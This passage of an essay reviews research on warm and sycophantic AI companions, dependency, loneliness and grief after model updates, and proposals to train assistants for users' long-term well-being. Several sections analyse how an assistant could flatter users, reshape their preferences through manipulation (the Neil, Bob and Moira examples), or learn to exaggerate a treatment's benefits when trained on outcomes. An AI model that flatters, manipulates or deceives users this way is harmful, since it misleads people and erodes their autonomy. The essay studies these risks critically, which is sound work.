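We also can't be sure that warmth itself attracted people, because the steering made the model more sycophantic. On standard tests, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a somewhat wider range of λ than the experiment used. Some participants may have grown attached to the model because it agreed with them.

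### The 23% who liked it less and wanted it more

The averages could hide people whose liking and wanting moved in opposite directions. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated separate trends in liking and wanting for each participant and sorted people into four groups.

| | Separation distress rose | Separation distress fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

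The researchers regard the 23.0% as showing signs of dependency. The figure covers all participants, including people who spent the month debating policy with a cold model, so it is not the share of users whom warm AI made dependent. It also depends only on the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking slipped from 80 to 79 while their sadness rose from 10 to 11 would count. And sadness at the end of the week is not quite the same as a drive to go back, since a person can be sad that a holiday is over without craving another.

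The table even suggests that liking and wanting mostly moved together. Liking fell for 41.1% of participants, and separation distress rose for 68.2%. If the two trends had been unrelated, we would expect

0.411 × 0.682 ≈ 28%

of participants to show both, which is more than actually did. The 23% is therefore poor evidence that some special process was pulling liking and wanting apart.

The comparison between randomised groups is better evidence. The researchers express it as a number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology of how many people must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected:

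number needed to harm = 1/(risk if exposed − risk if not exposed)

The number needed to harm was 23 for warm versions compared with cold ones, an added risk of about 4.3 percentage points. Combined with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that roughly 21% of people with cold versions and 25% of people with warm ones showed the pattern. In a group of 23, that is about five people with a cold version and six with a warm one. The number needed to harm was 11 for people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one, an added risk of about 9 percentage points.

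The evidence for the first difference is moderate. The researchers tested only for an increase in risk, and a test for a change in either direction would have given a borderline result. "Harm" is also a technical term here, since the trend lines can't show whether anyone's life went worse than it otherwise would have.

### Worse off than whom?

People who spent the month discussing emotional topics ended it with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues also had a separate group of 1,506 people who talked to the model once and then answered questions roughly a month later. Using this group as the baseline changes how to interpret the difference, which on its own might suggest that confiding in an AI damages people.

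| Daily conversations about | Compared with | Difference in emotional health | Randomised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional topics | Daily political conversations | −0.06 | yes |
| Emotional topics | One conversation | 0.01, not distinguishable from 0 | no |
| Political topics | One conversation | +0.09 | no |

Daily emotional conversations appear slightly worse for people than daily political ones, such as arguments about housing policy, but neither better nor worse than a single conversation. These results therefore give people no reason to prefer talking to the model about their feelings over hardly using it, or the reverse. The researchers suggest that people who had emotional conversations may have missed an opportunity to benefit rather than been directly harmed.

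The second and third rows are weaker evidence than the first because the researchers did not assign people at random between the two studies. They recruited both groups in the same way and adjusted for health at the start, but people who sign up for a month of daily sessions may differ in ways that no adjustment captures. A regular paid appointment might also improve someone's mood, whatever it involves. If so, the emotional conversations could have cancelled out some of that benefit. A fair comparison would then be with a daily appointment that didn't involve AI.

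*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), a trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people for four weeks. The researchers varied whether the chatbot used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended. None of these differences had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Since every group used a chatbot, the trial couldn't show whether using one at all helped or hurt. People who chose to use it more had worse outcomes, but this may be because lonelier people had more reason to use it.

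In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others, by 0.10 on a standardised scale, and met more people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after they resumed using AI. Some said they had asked other people for help they would normally have sought from an assistant. However, 84% of participants mainly used AI for practical tasks, so the study is better evidence about AI replacing small everyday contacts than about AI replacing a friend.

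The other experiment tested a companion directly. According to SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026), the psychologist Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues gave nearly 300 first-semester students one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted another new student they didn't know, some talked to an AI companion designed to be as supportive as possible, and some wrote one sentence about their day in a private journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. The companion did no better than the journal, so it apparently did no harm compared with doing almost nothing, but students who talked to it missed the benefit of texting a stranger.

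### Relief from loneliness and grief after updates

Other evidence is more favourable to companions. In an experiment reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Erik Hermann, a marketing scholar quoted in Schoenberger's article on the study, calls this evidence of "momentary relief". That may explain why Li's students got no lasting benefit. A conversation can make someone feel less lonely for the evening without reducing their loneliness two weeks later, just as the warm versions in Kirk's experiment improved people's moods but not their health.

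Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2026. People who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being, but those who used them mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users. Only 12% gave companionship as their main purpose, although about half described their chatbot as something like a friend, companion or romantic partner.

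Self-disclosure usually does people good in human relationships. But in Zhang and colleagues' survey, among people who mainly wanted companionship, those most willing to confide in a chatbot reported the lowest well-being. This could mean that confiding in a chatbot is bad for them, but people in distress also have more to confide. Of the most revealing conversations that participants shared, 61% concerned emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts. One user recalled foster parents who had called them "bad", and asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent". The chatbot did not necessarily cause such a person's unhappiness. Zhang and colleagues leave both explanations open because they surveyed people only once and the link with self-disclosure was significant in one of the two analyses that tested for it.

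Attachment also exposes people to loss. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a later study in which De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after two updates. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play, and some users took this as a romantic rejection. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which many users found colder than the model they were used to. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Of the posts expressing such loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope".

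People who post on these forums are probably more attached than most, and posts alone can't establish a diagnosis. Still, the updates seem to have harmed some users compared with leaving the chatbots as they were. Whether these users would have been better off never starting is a separate question. Their grief can't settle it, because people suffer both when they lose something good for them and when they lose a drug. Parfit stipulated that his addict's supply would never run out, but a company can change or withdraw a companion at any time. De Freitas says that attachment to an AI is not a problem in itself and can make people more resilient, but that the risk is being left vulnerable to what the company does.

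### Whether attachment and addiction are the right words

People who use AI companions may not be attached to them in the psychological sense. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues, who concluded that the 12 studies they examined had demonstrated neither attachment in this sense nor a distinct addiction. In classic attachment theory, someone attached to a person wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, feels secure enough with them to explore the world, and suffers when they are apart. Addiction involves losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite serious harm. A person can turn to a chatbot for reassurance without meeting either definition.

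By these standards, Kirk and colleagues measured parts of attachment, mainly sadness at separation and wanting to discuss problems between sessions. They could hardly have detected loss of control, because they set when and for how long participants talked to the model. They acknowledge that their results look less like a severe addiction than a mild habit that may displace better activities.

Other researchers do speak of addiction. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, distinguish people addicted to escapist role-play, to artificial companions and to asking endless questions. Both views could be right, since some people may lose control of a habit that most users manage well. If addiction is defined narrowly, people could also be harmed without being addicted. Someone could limit themselves to half an hour a night with a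 companion, feel no craving, and still have a worse life than they would have had without it.

### When human company seems out of reach

Moira moves to a new town at sixty and joins a choir and a walking group. The other members aren't unkind to her, but they never phone her, and after a year she stops going. She now talks to a companion app every evening and says she doesn't want friends.

Some people who settle for an AI companion may not be like Moira. They may know exactly what it lacks and use it because the alternative is an evening alone. "We're lonely, not stupid," a user called Kay told Axios (*AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*, 2026). Such a person still prefers what she can't get and has adapted only her behaviour, as Jayamma did at the brick kiln on Baber's reading.

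Moira now prefers the companion to friends. If she formed this preference because friends seemed out of reach, it is adaptive, like the fox's indifference to the grapes. It would not be adaptive if she had spent years among good friends, found them tiring and then discovered that she preferred the companion, because she would have learned something about herself.

Her case also depends on whether human company is really out of reach or only seems so to her. If people in the choir liked her but were too shy to phone, her preference rests partly on a mistake. Under an idealised desire account, we would then ask what she would want if she knew this. But if she is right about the choir, or is housebound and rarely meets anybody, correcting her beliefs would not help because they are true.

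To apply Elster's test, someone from the choir could invite Moira to supper every week for a few months. If she begins to look forward to it, her indifference probably depended on having no invitations. If she goes every week and would still rather be at home with the app, we have more reason to believe her. Li's experiment similarly gave students a stranger to text, and they became less lonely. This suggests that for some lonely people, useful human contact is easier to find than it seems. Unlike Moira, though, new students are surrounded by other people looking for friends.

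The companion could also have helped change what Moira wants. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warm version increased people's interest in AI companionship. This doesn't show that their interest in human company fell, and their social health did not get worse. Moira may have given up on friends before she opened the app.

### What a companion may lack

Even if Moira is right that she enjoys her evenings, an objective-list theorist can still say that she lacks friendship, because friends care about each other. A friend would worry if Moira didn't come home, and would sometimes need her help. Stanford University (2026) reports that Zhang and Zhao see a lack of reciprocity as one possible reason why confiding in chatbots isn't associated with higher well-being, since a chatbot can't share personal information in return as a human can.

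On a desire account, whether the app benefits Moira depends on what she wants. If she wants a calm voice and a reason to go over her day, she gets both. If she wants someone to care about her and the app doesn't, her desire is unfulfilled even if she feels loved. This is the difference between desire satisfaction and felt satisfaction, and a warm design can hide it. In Kirk's experiment, users of warm versions placed the AI about 14 points closer to "friend" on a 100-point scale between tool and friend. They also became somewhat more inclined to think that AI is conscious, although most still doubted it. A model that claims to have lived through something it hasn't misleads its users, whether or not an AI could ever care about anybody.

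Some products also imitate a friend who needs you. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes chatbots that seem needy and depend on the user to check on them every day. If Moira has always wanted to be useful to someone, looking after such a chatbot may feel to her as if it fulfils that wish. But she is not being useful to the chatbot unless it really needs her, and she may turn down a neighbour's invitation so that she can keep it company.

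A hedonist wouldn't count any of this as a loss unless friendship would have been more enjoyable. On the mixed view Parfit suggests, mutual care would do Moira much less good if she didn't want it while she had it. It therefore matters more that she no longer wants friends, because an invitation might have to revive that desire before friendship could do her much good.

Someone who puts friendship at the top of the list of goods still has to explain how the app harms Moira. A novel can't offer mutual care either, yet few people think reading harms lonely people. An evening with the app is worse than an evening with a friend because it lacks mutual care. But if Moira would otherwise have watched television, she probably lost no friendship by using the app.

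### Comfort for an isolated person

We can set the comfort of a companion against the friendships it might cost. Let c be what the app's comfort is worth to Moira, f what a good friendship would be worth, p₀ her chance of making a friend without the app and p₁ her chance with it. On whichever theory of well-being supplies the values, her expected gain from the app is

c − (p₀ − p₁) × f

Suppose a companion app gives a user a benefit of 3, and making a friend would give her a benefit of 20. If the app lowers her chance of making a friend from 30% to 10%, she loses 4 in expected benefit and is worse off by 1 overall. If her chance was already only 5%, she can lose at most 1, so she gains at least 2 overall. The more isolated someone really is, the less human company the app can take from them. The same app could therefore harm a shy student in a busy hall of residence and benefit a housebound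 widow, even though both would give it the highest rating.

This is the best argument for AI companions, and Moira's adaptive preference doesn't defeat it. She may have stopped wanting friends for a bad reason and still be better off with the app than with nothing. De Freitas argues similarly in *Can AI make us less lonely?* that societies are handling loneliness badly enough that they should keep an open mind about any tool that helps.

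The argument works only if c is more than trivial, and the evidence for that is mixed. For a hedonist, at least, relief that lasts only an evening is still worth having every evening. But Zhang and colleagues found no sign that companionship from chatbots made up for having few close friends. Kirk's participants were a cross-section of British adults, so an average effect of zero could hide benefits to isolated people, or harms. The size of p₀ − p₁ is uncertain too. Zhao's participants saw more people when they gave up AI, but in the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with a flattering assistant spent as much time with others as people with a neutral one.

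Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, accept that companions may comfort people at low cost but accuse the companies of exploiting loneliness. That could be true even if every user benefits. A trader who charges a thirsty traveller a month's wages for water leaves the traveller better off but still takes unfair advantage. Similarly, a company could treat Moira unfairly even if its app doesn't harm her, so her high rating doesn't show that the company treats her fairly.

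Her contentment is a good reason not to take the app away, especially since people who lose AI companions can suffer badly. It is a much weaker reason to stop inviting her to things, because she can come to supper and keep the app.

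## A proposal to train assistants for long-term well-being

If ratings are a poor guide to whether an assistant benefits people, developers could train it for users' long-term well-being instead. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that providers should offer at least one mode trained and evaluated this way, which users would have to opt into. The usual mode would stay the same for coding, summaries and other work where people can judge an answer at once. The new mode would be for relationships, habits and hard decisions, where the answer someone likes may not be the one that helps them.

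One example in the proposal is a user who keeps asking whether someone they are attracted to is interested. "They're probably just busy" is a kind answer and may well be true. But if the assistant keeps giving it for weeks, the user may put off looking honestly at the situation. Someone rating the answers one at a time would not notice this problem, because no single answer is bad.

### Over what period, for whom and in what role

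Anderson and colleagues think that current training settles three questions by default. One is when to judge whether an answer succeeded. Now, an answer succeeds if the user likes it at the end of the turn. Anderson and colleagues would instead look at what happened days or weeks later.

Another question is whose interests count. Training on Joan's ratings leaves out the interests of her brother, who was expecting help with his move. Anderson and colleagues would add limits on harm to other people and on damage to a shared understanding of facts, and would check whether the assistant flatters some groups and challenges others. An assistant might then tell Joan to apologise because her brother deserves it. That advice could be good even if it didn't benefit Joan, so its being good isn't evidence that candid answers benefit the people who get them.

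The last question is what role the assistant should play. Suppose Joan asks for a message cancelling dinner with her brother. As a concierge, the assistant would write it. As a collaborator, it would help her think through what she wants to happen between them. As a coach, it might point out that she has cancelled twice and had said she wanted to see more of him. She could ignore this, switch the assistant to another role or tell it to write the message anyway. Over a longer conversation, the assistant would also look for signs of trouble, such as lost sleep, repeated requests for reassurance or reliance on it for ordinary decisions. If it saw them, it would first slow down and point out the pattern, and suggest outside help only if that wasn't enough.

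Training for this is hard because if Joan is happier in a month, nobody knows which of two hundred answers helped. Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal. The least demanding is a score for each answer based on features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to see another person's point of view. A more demanding method trains a second model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, and uses its predictions as interim scores. The most demanding method compares whole histories and favours those that ended in less regret. The paper reports no trial of such a mode.

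### What the measures would count

Anderson and colleagues define well-being broadly, as a person's longer-term functioning and how their life turns out, without committing to one philosophical account. But a developer has to choose a measure, and each measure fits some accounts better than others.

| Measure | Account it fits best | Likely result for a user whose standards have fallen |
|---|---|---|
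| Regret about a decision | Desire account, using later desires | Little regret |
| Progress towards the user's goals | Desire account, using stated goals | Good progress towards modest goals |
| Satisfaction with Life Scale | Global desire account | High score |
| PERMA Profiler | Objective list, with some hedonism | Possibly high, because users rate themselves |
| Accuracy of the user's beliefs | Objective list, unless the user wants the truth | Detects mistakes but not lowered hopes |

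On the Satisfaction with Life Scale, people rate their agreement with five statements, such as that their life is close to their ideal. The PERMA Profiler covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Someone who doesn't care about accomplishment could get a lower PERMA score while living exactly as they want, so a developer who trained an assistant to raise the score would be relying on an objective list of what makes a life go well. But people still answer by their own standards, so the profiler doesn't provide an independent check on how their relationships are going.

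Moira, who gave up on the choir and now spends her evenings with a companion app, would score well on most of these measures. She regrets nothing, she has the quiet evenings she wants, and she may rate her relationships as fine because she expects little from them. Checking her beliefs would reveal a problem only if she were wrong about the choir.

To detect the rest, a developer would need facts that don't depend on Moira's expectations, such as how many people she could call in an emergency. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, proposes judging systems by how much they add to people's lasting capabilities, compared with what would have happened without the systems. By that standard, having no one to call would count even if Moira didn't mind it. But the provider would have to know a lot about her private life. Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-up is a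 risk to privacy and want to collect as little data as possible, with consent. The measures most likely to detect an adapted preference would therefore be the hardest to use in such a mode.

### When the assistant can change what the user wants

Another problem with a follow-up survey is that the assistant may have changed what the user wants in the meantime, so she would judge its advice by her new wants.

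Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this problem formally. Developers usually model a task as a set of situations and actions, with one fixed reward function that scores what the system does. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind θ that the person could be in. An action a can then change both the situation s and the state of mind:

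(s, θ) → (s′, θ′), with the score R_θ(s, a, s′)

The same action can get different scores from different states of mind, and the model leaves open which θ to use.

Suppose that on each of two Fridays, Moira's assistant can either leave her alone or press her to go to the choir supper. At the start, she scores being left alone at 1 and being pressed at −3. If the assistant presses her, she goes, and from then on she wants company and scores being pressed at 6 and being left alone at −3.

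| What the assistant does | By her initial preferences | By her current preferences each Friday | By her final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone twice | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Leaves her alone, then presses her | −2 | −2 | 3 |
| Presses her, then leaves her alone | −2 | −6 | 3 |
| Presses her twice | −6 | 3 | 12 |

If the assistant presses her twice, the total is −3 − 3 = −6 by her initial preferences, −3 + 6 = 3 by her current preferences on each Friday, and 6 + 6 = 12 by her final preferences. An assistant that maximised her initial preferences would leave her alone, and one that maximised either of the others would press her. By her final preferences, pressing her on even a single Friday would be worthwhile, because her discomfort at the time would no longer count.

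We might be glad if the assistant got Moira to the supper. But the same table could describe Neil, who likes seeing his friends. His assistant presses him to stay in and talk to it, which he dislikes at first and then comes to prefer. In Carroll and colleagues' version of the point, a system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and an AI personal trainer gets Diana off the sofa. The two cases have the same mathematical structure, so we can't approve of the trainer and condemn what happens to Bob by using a rule based only on the structure and the scores. To treat the cases differently, we need a view about which changes are good for people or which ways of changing people are legitimate.

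Relying on what people wanted before the assistant got involved can serve them badly, even though it may seem safest. It would keep Moira at home even if she would have been glad to go out. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when developers recorded his preferences, an assistant that maximised them would keep showing him conspiracy theories and would draw him back if he lost interest. Asking him again later might not help, since he could repeat his answer. Relying on initial preferences can also reward an assistant for changing someone. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that maximised his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

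Judging an assistant over a longer period, as Anderson and colleagues want, can reveal delayed harms, such as when people click on clickbait but later trust it less. But it also gives manipulation more time to raise the assistant's score. Bob scores each step without conspiracy theories at 10. He scores the first conspiracy theory he sees at −100, but seeing it changes his preferences, and he scores each later one at 100. If each step is scored by the preferences he has at that step, influencing him for two steps gives a total of 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone. Over three steps, influencing him gives 100, compared with 30. A system judged over the longer period would therefore learn to influence him.

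Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing which preferences to count and find faults in all of them. The most cautious rule lets a system act only if the person would rate the result at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences they could come to have. Under this rule, a system could only leave Moira alone. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that in practice a system following it would often do nothing. They would let systems influence people within limits, one of which is that the person should, at the end, still endorse how things went. Neil would endorse it, so to exclude his case Kanwal and Tran would need their separate limit on manipulation, which requires an account of what manipulation is.

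Carroll and colleagues also discuss the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's test, that people should judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it happens. The proposed opt-in mode nearly meets this test. Choosing the mode shows some approval beforehand, and a follow-up about regret checks for approval afterwards. If Moira asked a coach to press her to go out even when she didn't feel like it, the table would no longer describe her, because she would want to be pressed from the start. The proposal therefore works best for people who already want to change.

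### Targets other than preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for a general assistant. They accept that asking what people would want if they were better informed can help, but only when people change their minds because they have learned something. When people adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, their new preferences are not better informed than the old ones.

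They would instead train assistants to meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate. Such an assistant would be unsure what the user values and admit that some choices are hard. It would help people make informed decisions without trying to optimise their lives, and would let their values change without manipulating them. It could tell Moira about the supper but not scheme to get her there. This is a sensible standard of conduct, much like a professional code. It leaves open whether Moira is worse off at home, and a developer would still have to decide which ways of changing her values are acceptable.

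In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue for a richer description of what people care about, because preferences mix people's values with addiction, passing fads and social pressure. Economists have tried to "launder" preferences by removing such influences, but deciding what counts as a distortion requires a standard that doesn't come from the preferences themselves. Nussbaum made much the same argument about informed desires. Edelman and colleagues would restrict what can count as a value. A value might have to be something a person cares about for more than its usefulness, or it might have to correct a mistake in the value it replaces.

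One method uses a chatbot to interview people about what they pay attention to when they make a choice. In a study of this method, participants considered how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who was thinking about an abortion. Some who began by quoting the Bible ended up caring about whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. Of the participants, 89% thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

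An interview like this might show that Moira likes the app because it asks about her day, and that she would love somebody to notice if she were ill. In that case, she would still value being cared for, even though she says she doesn't want friends. The interview would be less useful for Hawkins's housewife, who sincerely values obedience for its own sake. A developer could ask whether her obedience corrects a mistake in what she valued before, but would then be judging her values rather than only recording them. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical.

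Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, appeal to people's aspirations for AI, since people say they want accurate and honest assistants but reward flattering ones. They would have developers aim for a competent assistant, meaning one whose advice works, and forbid it from being inaccurate, dishonest or unlawful in pursuit of that goal. Advice about a quarrel, for example, would succeed if it helped repair the relationship, whether or not the user liked it.

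Kazeev and Phan also identify a danger in training on outcomes, which applies to Anderson and colleagues' proposal too. Inflated confidence in a treatment makes patients more likely to stick to it, so an assistant that developers reward for patients' health could learn to exaggerate a treatment's benefits. Suppose an honest answer leads to an outcome worth 5, and a lie to one worth 7. If developers subtract 1 for lying, the lie still scores higher, 6 to 5. Kazeev and Phan would therefore rule out all lies, even beneficial ones. Anderson and colleagues treat truthfulness as one of several training targets and would set explicit bounds on manipulation. They could adopt the stricter rule without giving up anything important.

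Honesty would help Joan, because the flattering answer misled her. It would help Moira less if she is right about the choir. Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine what counts as success, so a competent assistant would help Moira have pleasant evenings alone.

### The charge of paternalism

Anderson and colleagues compare the assistant they want to a therapist, a mentor and a parent who doesn't give in to every request for sweets. Adults choose their therapists and can leave them, but children don't choose their parents, who may overrule them because children can't yet judge for themselves. Critics of the proposal fear that an assistant would be paternalistic, interfering with adults' choices for their own good as if they were children.

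They worry that a company would decide what counts as a good life for millions of people who disagree about it. Terlazzo raises a similar objection to states doing this. The company would also know little about each person. Joan may be cancelling dinners because her brother drinks and insults her, and she may not want to tell a coach about it. Even when the assistant is right, she may reasonably want to make her own mistakes. Anderson and colleagues also point out that revenue targets reward continued use even when people would be better off using the product less, so a company might find it convenient to define well-being in a way that includes talking to its assistant every day.

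Opting in answers part of this. Someone who picks a coach has asked for criticism, like someone who hires a personal trainer. But people can consent only to what they understand, and Joan can't tell from the word "coach" whether the developers measure success by her regret, her life satisfaction or the state of her relationships. Anderson and colleagues would require providers to disclose what each mode is optimised for and how they evaluate it. They also concede that opting in "does not remove all paternalism", because defaults, labels and interface design can still steer people. They want providers to audit those choices too.

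Their second safeguard is for the assistant to explain briefly why it disagrees, using the evidence or goals the user has stated. If it tells Joan that she said in March she wanted to see more of her brother, she can check whether that is true and whether she still wants it. However, an assistant trained on outcomes may learn to give the most persuasive reasons, whether or not they are good. Users may not notice, since Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily follow an assistant's advice.

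If users can override the assistant, it can't force anything on them. But this power can also cause a problem, as it does for Alice, a person Carroll and colleagues describe. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If she can override the rule at once, she loses the help she asked for, and if she can't, the assistant is controlling what she eats. A delay might be a reasonable compromise, like the one on the phone limits that Allcott and colleagues tested. Alice could cancel her rule, but the change would take effect the next day.

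Being able to override an assistant protects people less when the assistant has changed what they want. By the second Friday, Neil could tell his assistant to stop pressing him to stay in, but he no longer wants it to stop.

Together, the safeguards are a good answer to the complaint that a coach would coerce people, but they don't make the coach neutral about what is good for people. A developer could come closer to neutrality by training only on users' progress towards their own goals and on whether they regret their decisions. Anderson and colleagues suggest using the PERMA Profiler and the Satisfaction with Life Scale to evaluate whole studies, which is less intrusive than training the assistant to raise each person's score. But the more a developer defers to users' goals, the less likely the assistant is to help someone whose goals have shrunk.

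### People who see nothing wrong

People who already feel that something is wrong are the most likely to choose a coach. Many of the phone users Allcott and colleagues surveyed didn't want to change their habits, and the flattering assistant was the favourite in Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison. Joan is pleased to be told that she did nothing wrong, and Colin thinks his poems are superb, so neither has a reason to look for another mode.

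This also makes the mode hard to evaluate. People who sign up for a coach may be ready to change anyway, so comparing them with everyone else would make the mode look better than it is. A provider could make a fair comparison among volunteers by giving half of them the mode at once and making the others wait. That would still not measure the mode's effect on people who would never volunteer.

Making the ordinary mode more honest would help Joan and Colin. An assistant that declines to call a bad poem superb isn't overriding anyone's choice, and Colin can still ask for encouragement. Anderson and colleagues say their position doesn't require replacing the default, so under their proposal alone, users who never opted in could keep getting flattery. Kazeev and Phan's rules would apply to everyone.

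People with adapted preferences may need a chance to find out what they are missing. A provider could offer everyone two weeks with a coach and then let them return to what they had before, which would be another way of lowering the vine for Elster's fox. The coach might simply make people like coaching, so the provider could ask them beforehand what would make the two weeks worthwhile, and ask afterwards whether it happened. Some people would decline the offer, and others would try the coach and prefer what they had before. Either choice would be better evidence of what they want than if they had never had the option.

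Moira might well decline. Her assistant could still mention the choir supper when she asks what is on in town that week, and drop the subject if she isn't interested. That would give her another option without pressing her to take it.
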